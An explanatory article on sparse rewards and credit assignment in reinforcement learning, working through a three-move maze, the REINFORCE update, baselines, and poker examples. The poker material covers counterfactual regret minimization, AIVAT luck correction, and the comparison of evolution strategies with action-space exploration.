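# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning and the difficulty of credit assignment

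## How a learning agent uses rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being given the right answers. The program acts and occasionally receives a number, called the reward, which is higher when things have gone well. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that led to higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to play board games and video games, steer stratospheric balloons and design circuits, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

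In many of these tasks, rewards are sparse, meaning that they are zero or absent after nearly every action. A chess program, for example, may make forty moves before it learns that it has lost, and the result alone does not show which move lost the game. Credit assignment means estimating how much each action contributed to the rewards that followed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) treats it as a crucial step towards using reinforcement learning in the real world, because feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and delayed and carries little information about its causes.

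### A maze with three choices

In a simple example, a program called the agent starts at a fork in a very small maze. If it turns right, it enters a closed wing where it can move around but never get out. If it turns left, it comes to a pillar, which it can pass on either side to reach a last fork. There, the left turn is the exit and the right turn is a dead end. The agent has three moves. It receives a reward of 1 if the third move takes it through the exit, and 0 otherwise.

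The agent's state is everything about its current situation that affects what can happen next. In the maze, this is the agent's location. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, as a poker player sees only some of the cards. Each turn the agent takes in the maze is an action, and the policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action. A beginner in the maze might have a much simpler policy, such as tossing a coin at every choice.

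An episode is one complete attempt, which in the maze runs from the start to the third move. Many papers call it a trajectory or rollout. The horizon is the number of actions in an episode, which is 3 in the maze. It is written T, or H in theoretical papers. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The goal is to learn a policy that maximizes the expected return.

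The maze uses an outcome reward, a single score for the whole episode, given when it ends. An extra half point for turning left at the first fork would be a process reward, a score for an individual step. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed under the current policy. An agent that chooses each direction at random with equal odds has a pass rate of one in four, because it must choose correctly at the first and last forks, and its choice at the pillar does not matter.

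That figure is also the value of the starting position. A value function, V(s), gives the return to be expected from state s if the agent carries on with its current policy. Its companion Q(s,a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and only then carries on as usual. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is, on average, than the policy's usual choice in the same situation. For the coin-tossing agent, the advantage is easy to calculate by hand.

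| Choice | Q(s,a) | V(s) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fork, left | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| First fork, right | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Pillar, either side | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Last fork, left | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Last fork, right | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

These numbers depend on the policy as well as the maze. Suppose the agent had already learned to always turn left at the last fork. Turning left there would then have an advantage of 0, because it would be no better than the agent's usual choice. The advantage of turning left at the first fork would rise from 1/4 to 1/2.

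For this reason among others, the advantage may not be what people mean by "credit". Pignatelli and colleagues found no settled mathematical definition in the literature. Several of the descriptions they collect treat credit as the contribution of each earlier action to an outcome that did occur, whereas the advantage averages over everything that might follow an action. They formulate the problem as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because the agent doesn't have the table above. It has only the episodes it has played and the return from each.

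### The basic update

The most direct way to learn from episodes is the policy gradient, in its simplest form known as REINFORCE. The agent plays an episode with return R. The training procedure then changes the policy's parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · [∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, α is a small step size, and ∇ is the change in the parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. The update increases the log-probability of every action the agent took in proportion to the return, or decreases it if the return is negative.

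The formula is derived from the expected return, which is the sum over all possible episodes of each episode's return multiplied by its probability. Making high-return episodes more probable raises this sum. An episode's probability is the product of the chance of the first action, the chance that the world responds as it does, the chance of the second action, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world's responses then drop out because changing the policy's parameters does not affect them, so the agent can learn without a map of the maze. One term per action remains, and each is multiplied by the same R.

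Suppose the coin-tossing agent happens to turn left, pass the pillar on the right and turn left again, which gives a return of 1. If the agent keeps a separate pair of adjustable scores for each choice (turned into probabilities by the usual softmax formula) and the step size is 0.1, the probability of each of those three actions rises from 50% to about 52.5%. The update reinforces the choice at the pillar as much as the two turns that got the agent out, although the table shows that the credit due to the three actions was 1/4, 0 and 1/2.

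Failures are no more informative. With a return of 0, the update is zero and the agent learns nothing from the attempt. Practitioners therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, before they multiply. With a baseline of 1/4, each action in a successful episode is weighted by +3/4 and each action in a failed one by −1/4. Suppose an agent correctly turns left, passes the pillar and then turns right into the dead end. The update gives both turns the same weight of −1/4, making the correct turn less likely along with the mistake.

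Discounting does not fix this, because the discount depends on when the agent acted, not on what the action did. Many implementations credit each action only with the discounted reward still to come. With γ = 0.9, the three pushes in the successful episode become 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so passing the pillar on the right gets a larger push than the first turn, which did matter.

Even so, the update is right on average. The agent gets out equally often whether it passes the pillar on the left or the right, so over many episodes the pushes toward each side cancel. The pushes at the first fork don't cancel, because every successful episode began with a left turn. The average push on an action equals its advantage multiplied by how often the agent takes it. A single final reward therefore carries information about individual actions, but the agent can extract it only by comparing many episodes that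 differ in the relevant choice.

### Rewards that are rare, late or lumped together

In chess, a reward comes once per game, long after the opening moves, and covers all the moves at once. These three conditions occur together so often that writers tend to use one word, "sparse" or "delayed", for all of them, but each can occur without the others.

An agent guessing the code to a lock with ten thousand possible codes, where each guess is one action, is rarely rewarded. But the right guess opens the lock immediately, so it is clear which action earned the reward.

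A delayed reward is one that arrives many steps after the action that earned it. Rewards can be delayed without being sparse. For example, a market gardener might sow one bed every day and, once the first beds are ninety days old, also harvest and weigh one bed every day. The gardener then gets a reward daily, and each weight belongs to a single bed, but it is evidence about a decision made ninety days earlier. A learner that credited today's harvest to this morning's sowing would link the reward to the wrong action.

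Suppose a darts player throws three darts in quick succession and hears only the total. The total comes within seconds and is rarely zero. But a total of 60 could be three single twenties, or one treble twenty and two complete misses, so the player can't tell from the total what each dart scored.

The three-move maze has two of these conditions in mild form. The reward comes two moves after the first turn, and one number covers everything the agent did. The reward is not rare, though, since a quarter of attempts succeed. If the maze had twenty forks, each with one right turn and one wrong turn that ends the attempt, the coin-tossing agent would get out on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Both mazes have sparse rewards in the strict sense, because only the last action can earn a reward, but their pass rates differ greatly, which the word "sparse" does not indicate.

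### Reaching a reward and knowing what earned it

In the twenty-fork maze, an agent that plays a hundred thousand episodes has about a nine in ten chance of never reaching the exit. In that case every return and every update is zero, and the agent finishes with the same random policy it started with. Even an ideal method for assigning credit would not help, because the agent has received no reward.

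This is the exploration problem. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* distinguishes exploration, which concerns an agent's ability to discover useful experiences, from credit assignment, which concerns its ability to incorporate them.

A maze can also pose the credit assignment problem without having sparse rewards. In one such maze, every route through twenty forks leads to the exit, where the reward is 2 if the agent turned left at the seventh fork and 1 if it turned right. The coin-tossing agent collects a reward in every episode and sees both rewards about equally often, so it has nothing left to discover. But only its seventh turn affects the reward, and the basic update reinforces all twenty turns equally. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a similar diagram, in which the agent has two actions in every state and the first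 action alone decides whether it will get the reward.

Tavakoli calls the two problems interdependent. In the long maze, for example, how much the agent learns from reaching the exit once affects how soon it is likely to reach it again. If the update raises the probability of each of the twenty correct turns from 50% to 52.5%, the chance of success on the next attempt rises from about one in 1,050,000 to about one in 395,000.

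### Where the problem got its name

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. Minsky had in mind games such as chess and checkers, in which a program makes a great many internal decisions and then finds out whether it won. He considered the obvious solution of dividing the credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each would get a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only for machines whose decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

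Minsky used Friedberg's learning system as a cautionary example. The system was supposed to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a program at random, ran it and, if the program worked, reinforced each instruction in its fixed location. It solved some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, which the system missed by rewarding instructions individually. He favoured rewarding partial goals along the way and training on a series of increasingly difficult problems, starting with ones the machine can already solve.

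Minsky's "decisions" included those inside the machine as well as the moves on the board. Later work separated the two. Structural credit assignment, in Tavakoli's terms, concerns which of the agent's internal components deserve credit for the outcome of an action, while temporal credit assignment concerns which action in a sequence deserves it. Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the temporal problem. It explored a two-part learning system that Andrew Barto and colleagues had used the year before to balance a pole on a moving cart. The system's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One part chose the actions. The other learned from the failures to produce an evaluation at every moment, so the first part did not have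 to wait for the pole to fall for feedback. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the name temporal-difference learning to the family of learning rules behind the second part.

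## What one poker hand says about the decisions in it

In the maze, the same three moves always led to the same place. Poker adds luck and hidden cards, so a good decision can lose chips and a bad one can win them. An agent that learns from results has to tell good decisions from bad ones, but it can't do so from the result of a single hand, as an example from Texas hold'em shows.

### The hand

In the two-player game, each player receives two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards, called the board, first three together, then a fourth, then a fifth. The players have a round of betting before the board appears and another after each of these three stages. A player can check (bet nothing) or bet, and the other can call by matching the bet, raise it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand from the board and their own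 two cards wins the pot. A flush (five cards of one suit) beats a pair or three of a kind.

The agent holds A♠ A♣ and its opponent holds Q♥ J♥. The board is K♥ 7♥ 4♣ 2♦, with one card to come. The aces are ahead, but the opponent has four hearts and needs one more for a flush. Of the 44 cards that could come, nine are hearts and beat the aces. The agent wins with the other 35, or 79.5% of the time.

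The pot contains 100 chips, and the agent can check or bet 100. For simplicity, we assume that the opponent calls any bet and that no betting follows the last card. Chips already in the pot belong to neither player, so the results below count gains and losses from this decision onwards.

| Last card | Bet | Check | Bet minus check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 35 safe cards | +200 | +100 | +100 |
| Any of 9 hearts | −100 | 0 | −100 |
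| Average | +138.6 | +79.5 | +59.1 |

Betting wins an average of (35 × 200 − 9 × 100) / 44, or about 139 chips, and checking wins an average of (35 × 100) / 44, or about 80, so betting is clearly better. But when a heart comes, which happens in about one hand in five, an agent that bet loses 100 chips and an agent that checked loses nothing. Judged by the results of those hands alone, checking looks like the better choice.

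### A good bet that loses and a bad call that wins

Losing to a heart on the last card also counts against the agent's earlier decisions in the hand. Suppose the agent bet 20 chips before the board appeared and 30 after the first three cards, and the opponent called both times, bringing the pot to 100. The agent then bets 100 and loses to the 9♥. Its return for the whole hand is −150, and the basic update makes all three bets less likely, even though all three were sound. A pair of aces is the best starting hand, and after the first three board cards it would have won with 616 of the 990 possible pairs of cards to come, or 62.2% of the time.

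In another hand, the agent has the Q♥ J♥ and the opponent has the aces. The board and the pot are the same, and the opponent bets 100. If the agent folds, it loses no more chips. If it calls, it wins 200 chips when one of nine cards comes and loses 100 when one of the other 35 does, an average loss of 38.6 chips. The agent should fold, but it calls, the 9♥ comes, and it finishes the hand 150 chips up. The update reinforces the bad call with the same weight that it used against the good bet.

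Over enough hands these errors cancel, as they did in the maze. On average, the aces win 35 of every 44 hands and the bad call wins the other nine. The number of hands the agent needs grows as feedback becomes rarer.

### Wins, chips and winning chances

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, most games give a reward only at the end, of −1, 0 or +1. In poker, the agent would get −1 both for the narrow loss to the 9♥ and for a loss in which it called three large bets with a hopeless hand. It would also have no reason to bet the aces, because they win 79.5% of the time whether it bets or checks. Playing more hands would not solve either problem, because the reward leaves out the size of the pot.

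Using chips as the reward corrects the goal, and an agent that maximizes its average chips will eventually learn to bet. But the number of chips won or lost in a single hand doesn't show which decision mattered. A loss of 150 chips could follow three good bets and an unlucky card, or two good bets and one reckless bet.

Another option is to track the agent's chance of winning through the hand. With the aces, that chance rises from 62.2% to 79.5% when the 2♦ appears and falls to zero when the 9♥ does. The fall comes after the agent's last decision, so it is bad luck. But this measure also ignores the stakes. Folding always reduces the chance of winning to zero, so an agent rewarded for its chance of winning would learn never to fold. To judge a decision, the agent needs to know how it changes the number of chips the agent can expect to win.

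| Measure | Aces bet, 9♥ comes | Q♥ J♥ calls, 9♥ comes |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | −1 | +1 |
| Chips from the decision onwards | −100 | +200 |
| Winning chance, against the alternative | no difference from checking | 20.5 points above folding |
| Expected chips, against the alternative | 59.1 above checking | 38.6 below folding |

The last row is the only one in which the good bet scores higher than checking and the bad call counts as a mistake. The quantity in that row is closely related to the advantage. But these calculations used both players' cards, and the agent sees only its own.

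### Cards the agent cannot see

Suppose the opponent holds 7♠ 7♦ instead, which makes three sevens with the board. Everything the agent can see is the same, but now it can win only if one of the two remaining aces comes. On average, betting loses 86.4 chips and checking gains 4.5.

The agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to make the same choice in both. If the opponent has the hearts four times in five and the sevens once in five, betting averages 93.6 chips and checking averages 64.5. Betting is therefore right, even though it loses 42 times in 44 when the opponent has the sevens. The agent should judge the bet against all the hands the opponent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

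In most forms of poker, an agent that folds does not see the opponent's cards, so folding the best hand and folding a worse one produce the same result. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, trained poker agents on a large collection of online hands but had to leave out folds, because records of past games also lack the folded cards.

The value of a bet also depends on how the player plays other hands. *Student of Games* (2021) explains that players must avoid revealing private information through their actions. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, found that in one common situation GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best starting hands. Each of those raises might look good by itself, but an observant opponent could work out that the player held a strong hand and fold.

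### Counterfactual regret minimization

For about two decades, poker programs have dealt with these problems by comparing each action with its alternatives across the cards that both players might hold. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the standard method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program plays against itself for many rounds and keeps a running score, called regret, for every action in every situation it can distinguish. Each such situation is called an information set, such as holding the aces against an opponent who could have either the hearts or the sevens.

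After T rounds, the regret for action a at information set I is:

R(I,a) = (1/T) · Σ p(I) · [u(a) − u(σ)]

The sum runs over the rounds. u(σ) is the average result from I under the program's current strategy σ, and u(a) is the average result if the program always takes action a at I and otherwise follows σ. The weight p(I) is the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the program tried to get there. The method is called "counterfactual" because it assumes the program tries to reach I, which lets the program learn about situations its strategy would usually avoid.

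In the next round, the program chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

Suppose a small game in which the agent always has the aces, the opponent has the hearts four times in five and the sevens otherwise, and the opponent can now fold to a bet. Both players begin by choosing actions at random.

In the first round, betting averages 96.8 chips and checking 64.5, compared with 80.7 for the random mixture. The regrets are therefore +16.1 for betting and −16.1 for checking, and the agent switches to betting every time. The opponent updates too. It switches to folding with the hearts, because calling with them loses 38.6 chips on average, and to calling with the sevens.

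From the second round on, the opponent folds the hearts, so a bet wins only the existing pot from them and still loses heavily to the sevens. Betting was better when the opponent called everything, but it now averages 62.7 chips, 1.8 fewer than checking. The regret for checking rises by 1.8 a round (leaving out the division by T, which affects both actions equally) and becomes positive after the tenth round. The agent then checks occasionally, then more often, and from the thirtieth round it checks every time. This change didn't require playing the hand to a win or a loss, because every step used averages over all 44 possible last cards.

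Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the overall regret in the game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at each information set, and that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies over all the rounds therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. This is why the program keeps the average as well as its latest strategy.

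For limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar cards together to reduce the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 1.65 × 10¹². They also sampled cards in each round instead of averaging over all of them. Sampling brings back some luck, but the program still compares all its options on the same deal, and the remaining luck averages out in its running totals. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, even a perfect opponent in the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds.

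A later version called CFR+ was key to solving two-player limit hold'em, according to *Student of Games*. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) then gave less weight to regrets from early rounds, and one of its variants outperformed CFR+ in every game tested. The small game above suggests why this can help. The agent kept betting for nine rounds mainly because of a regret it had built up while its opponent was still playing at random.

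CFR can judge decisions clearly because, unlike most learning agents, it has the rules and the odds of every card, and it can return to any situation and try another action. Researchers have proposed counterfactual methods for more general tasks. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) presents one, which uses a test called Skill vs. Luck.

### Removing luck from match results

Luck also makes it hard to tell which of two finished players is better. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that a player who is stronger by 0.01 small bets per hand would need more than a million hands to be 95% sure of coming out ahead. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Claudico, a program that played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets).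 Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was on the edge of statistical significance.

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) corrects a player's results for luck. For each card dealt, it takes the position's average value over all the cards that could have come, subtracts the position's value after the card that did come, and adds the difference to the result.

After the agent bets the aces, its position is worth 138.6 chips. The correction removes the luck of the last card by cancelling the change in value that the card causes. A heart lowers the value to −100, so the correction is +238.6. A safe card raises it to 200, so the correction is −61.4. The corrected result is 138.6 in both cases.

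The value estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose they are 0 after a heart and 150 after a safe card, for an average of 119.3 over the 44 cards. The corrected results are then 19.3 with a heart and 169.3 with a safe card. They still average 138.6, and the gap between the lucky and unlucky hands falls from 300 chips to 150. Burch and colleagues proved that the full method is unbiased with any value function fixed in advance, so a player can't improve its expected score by changing its play to suit the estimator.

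AIVAT can also correct for a player's random choices if the evaluator knows their probabilities. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to bet or check the aces, accurate corrections give both choices the same score of 109.1. AIVAT therefore evaluates the whole strategy, not the individual bet. Averaging over other private cards the player could have held makes the estimate more precise, since the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way.

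Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10 in a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program, where the big blind was 2 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands are needed. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation only to 21.29, which would save about a third of the hands.

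The correction can change the apparent result of a match. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) compares estimates for Pluribus, a poker program that played 10,000 hands against human professionals. Its raw result was −70 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a standard error of 88, which is compatible with either winning or losing. The AIVAT estimate was +48 with a standard error of 25.

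Kim and Sandholm also show how to misuse the method. By fitting the value function to the hands they were evaluating, they could make all 14 players in the data appear to be winning by more than two big blinds per hand. With other fitted functions, they could make the same player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before they see the data.

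Researchers now use AIVAT to evaluate language models, which cost money to run for each hand. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, report a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands. How many hands this saves depends on the statistical test. Estimating a player's average result to within one big blind took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction under an approximate test, but only 1.37 times as many under a stricter test, whose precision depends on the largest possible payoff.

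A simpler way to reduce luck is to play each deal twice with the players' cards and seats swapped, as *Game Arena* (2026) does for language models. If each player bets when holding the aces and calls when holding the hearts, the 9♥ costs them both the same amount. The swap does not remove all the luck, because the players may act differently and reach different situations.

### Recent attempts to learn from poker results

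Several recent projects have given poker agents more to learn from than the result of each hand. Silue and colleagues used records of expert play to learn a reward for every decision, then trained an agent on it. Over a million simulated tournaments of two-player limit hold'em, this agent beat a standard agent that had learned only from the chips won by 0.096 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.014. An agent trained on a reward from an earlier version of the method lost to the same opponent by 0.693 big blinds per hand, so more frequent feedback did not help when the feedback was poor. The successful agent also had information from expert games that its opponent lacked, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reward timing.

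Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, made a closer comparison using a seven-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it to imitate expert play. One version then learned from the results of hands it played against itself, while another received a reward for each decision based on regrets from a CFR program. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, both versions improved on the original model. In Leduc hold'em, which has two rounds of betting and a shared card, the original model lost 47.9 chips on average per 100-game match, the version trained on results lost 72.6, and the version trained on regrets lost 9.8.

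A hundred games is a small sample. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 3.5 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em, which would come to about 35 chips over 100 games. Dai and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by replaying the same deals with the positions switched, and the regret-trained version scored higher than the results-trained version against each of the eight opponents, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Whether learning from results made the model worse is less clear, because the comparison doesn't include a score for the model after imitation alone.

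The better feedback in this experiment came from a program that had already computed a strategy for the game. *SpinGPT* (2025) similarly trains a language model on expert play and then on hands generated by a poker solver. Self-play can also produce a very strong player when simulating hands takes little compute. GTO Wizard AI, the benchmark opponent used by Provost and colleagues, trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, although it too relies on equilibrium-finding algorithms.

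## Why actions are harder to judge when more of them share one reward

The number of hands an agent needs to judge a decision depends on how often it sees a result and whether it changes its choices between results. The figures below are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to real learning methods.

### One total for a hundred hands

Suppose a poker player faces the same decision in every hand and has two options. One wins 0.5 units more on average, but the player doesn't know which. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 units, nearly all of it from the cards. The player chooses between the options by coin toss in each hand and wants to play until the 0.5-unit gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

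If the player sees the result of every hand, this takes about 6,400 hands. Each option then has 3,200 results, so each average has a standard error of 10/√3,200 (about 0.18), and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.25.

Now suppose the player sees only the total for each block of 100 hands. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 10 × √100, or 100 units. The player can still check whether totals tend to be higher in blocks where the coin landed on one option more often. The coin typically lands on each option 50 times in a block, give or take 5, and five extra hands with the better option add only 2.5 units to a total that luck moves by 100. Telling the options apart takes 6,400 totals, or 640,000 hands.

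If the player instead tosses the coin once per block and uses that option for all 100 hands, the better option adds 50 units to the total. Luck still moves the total by 100 units, but 64 totals, 32 for each option, are now enough.

| What the player sees | When the player tosses the coin | Results needed | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hand | Every hand | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Total of 100 hands | Every hand | 6,400 | 640,000 |
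| Total of 100 hands | Once per block | 64 | 6,400 |

Luck is ten times larger in a total over 100 hands than in a single hand, whatever the player chooses. If the player keeps one option throughout, its effect is 100 times larger, so one total is as informative as 100 separate results. If the option changes from hand to hand, most of its effect cancels out, and what remains is only ten times larger than in a single hand, just like the luck. The total is then no more informative than one hand's result, though it takes 100 hands to get.

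A player who sees only whether each block finished ahead or behind, and not its total, needs more blocks. If the totals follow a bell curve centred near zero, the number needed rises from 6,400 to about 10,000 when the option varies, and from 64 to about 100 when it stays the same.

### How noise grows in the policy gradient

In the basic update, the policy samples each action afresh, like a player who tosses a coin in every hand. If z_t is ∇ log π(a_t|s_t), the gradient that makes the action at step t more likely, and Z is the sum of z_t over all T steps, then the update from one episode is proportional to R·Z, where R is the episode's reward.

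Each push averages to zero over the policy's own choices because the probabilities in any state must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Pushes at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their sum, Z, grows like a random walk, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. If each push has an average squared length of c, then Z has an average squared length of cT after T steps.

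If the return is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, R² is never more than 1, so the variance of the update is at most cT. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for any final reward between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the return R is the sum of T independent rewards, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of R² is then μ²T² + σ²T. When no single action affects R very much, multiplying this by cT gives the approximate variance of the update, c(μ²T³ + σ²T²). The fastest-growing term scales as T³, as do the standard bounds that Wei and colleagues cite for accumulated rewards.

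Much of the difference between a variance that grows as T for a win or loss and one that grows as T³ for summed rewards comes from the choice of units. Dividing the total reward by T gives an average and divides the variance by T², but it gives the agent no new information. A better measure is the variance relative to the square of the average update, since the average update is the part useful for learning.

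In the poker example, every hand involves the same decision, so the average update grows in proportion to T and its square grows as T². The variance from luck also grows as T², so the player needs 6,400 totals regardless of block length. If the 100 hands involved 100 different decisions, each with its own parameters, the squared length of the average update would grow only as T. The variance relative to that square would then grow as T, and judging each decision would take 640,000 totals.

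Actions also become harder to judge as more of them share a win-or-loss reward. The reward's noise is bounded, but each action affects the outcome less as the number of actions grows. One better choice raises the player's chance of finishing ahead by about 2 percentage points in a single hand, but by only 0.2 points in a block of 100 hands.

Real tasks fall between these cases and can differ from both. *From Reasoning to Agentic (2026)*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, states that no universal multiplier gives the variance from the horizon alone. The variance also depends on how the pushes at different steps are related, on the baseline, and on which episodes the policy produces. Even for linear-quadratic control, a textbook problem with simple dynamics, the upper and lower bounds on the variance in *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic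 Regulator (2019)* depend on every parameter in the same way except the horizon and the stability of the system.

When rewards arrive during the episode, the agent can reduce the noise in its updates by crediting each reward only to earlier actions and discounting it. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients (2019)* gives a variance bound for this method that stays finite however long the episode lasts. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a thousand times larger. But a low discount factor biases the update against actions whose effects come late. In an environment with clusters of rewards, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports that larger discount factors worked better as the number of rewards per cluster fell from 20 to 2. Agents with sparse rewards may therefore need high discount factors, for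 which the bound allows the most variance.

### What a baseline removes

A baseline b changes the update from R·Z to (R − b)·Z. The average update stays the same because Z averages zero, and therefore b·Z does too. The size of the noise now depends on (R − b)² instead of R².

Suppose the player wins an average of 3 units per hand, and the total for a block of 100 hands has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Without a baseline, the average squared return is 300² + 100², or 100,000. Subtracting a baseline of 300 from each block's return removes the 90,000 that comes from the mean but leaves the 10,000 that comes from luck.

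| Return | Approximate variance without a baseline | With the average return as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of T noisy rewards | c(μ²T³ + σ²T²) | cσ²T² |
| Win or loss, pass rate p | cpT | cp(1 − p)T |

When the only outcomes are a win or a loss, a baseline reduces noise more if the agent succeeds more often. It cuts the noise by 90% at a success rate of 90%, by half at 50%, and by only 1% at 1%.

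The baseline can also vary with the situation, as a value function does, as long as it doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take. A value function can account for the luck of a strong starting hand, because the agent has already seen those cards, but not for cards still to come or for what the agent will happen to do later in the episode.

The average return is not quite the best constant to subtract. Episodes with a large Z add more noise than others, so the baseline should fit their returns most closely. Minimizing the average of (R − b)²‖Z‖², where ‖Z‖ is the length of Z, gives

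b* = E[R‖Z‖²] / E[‖Z‖²]

where E stands for an average over episodes. Suppose half of all episodes succeed with ‖Z‖² = 1 and the other half fail with ‖Z‖² = 9. The average return is 0.5, but the best baseline is 0.1. Using 0.1 reduces the average squared update from 1.25 to 0.45.

Li and colleagues extend this formula so that the baseline changes from one token to the next. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces, and each counts as an action. They trained language models on reasoning tasks and compared their method with the usual practice of subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. Under the usual practice, models often improved for hundreds of steps before the updates suddenly became much larger and performance collapsed. The new baseline prevented this, and groups of four attempts performed as well as groups of 32 had before.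 It gives different tokens different weights only to reduce noise, and adds no evidence about which tokens earned the reward.

### Varying the policy instead of the actions

An agent can also imitate the player who keeps one option for a whole block. Evolution strategies do this by making small random changes to the policy's parameters, playing a full episode with the changed policy, and recording the return. After n episodes, the method moves the original parameters towards the changes that did well:

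θ ← θ + (α/nδ) · (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_nε_n)

Here ε_i is the random change tested in episode i, and δ sets the size of the changes. The formula has no sum over actions. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that the variance of an update is roughly the variance of the return times a second factor. In the policy gradient, that factor is the variance of Z, which grows with T, while in evolution strategies it is the variance of the random changes, which does not depend on episode length. *Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation* (Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues) proves that, under a mild assumption, a closely related method has less noisy updates than REINFORCE.

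The drawback is that the method must now use one return to judge every parameter it changed. Suppose the poker player faces several kinds of decision equally often and sees only the total for each block of 100 hands. The player can toss a coin at every decision, or choose one option for each kind of decision and keep it for the whole block.

| Kinds of decision | Hands needed with a result after every hand | Totals only, options vary within the block | Totals only, options fixed for the block |
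|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 640,000 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 64,000 | 6.4 million | 640,000 |
| 100 | 640,000 | 64 million | 64 million |

Keeping the options fixed loses its advantage when a block has as many kinds of decision as hands. Each kind then comes up only once per block, so its effects cannot add up.

*Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2020) derives a similar rule for real agents. Varying the actions works better than varying the policy's parameters when the task requires more parameters than the number of action dimensions times the horizon. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 sensor readings and six joints to control, so a simple linear policy for it has 102 weights. By this rule, the two approaches should perform about equally well at a horizon of roughly 17 steps.

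The same researchers had already tested the effect of horizon in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019), using linear policies for HalfCheetah and a simulated swimmer. They gave both approaches 10,000 episodes' worth of steps at each horizon. Varying the actions worked better at short horizons, but varying the parameters worked much better at long ones, up to the maximum of 200 steps. In a one-step task with 21,840 parameters, varying the actions worked better, as the rule predicts.

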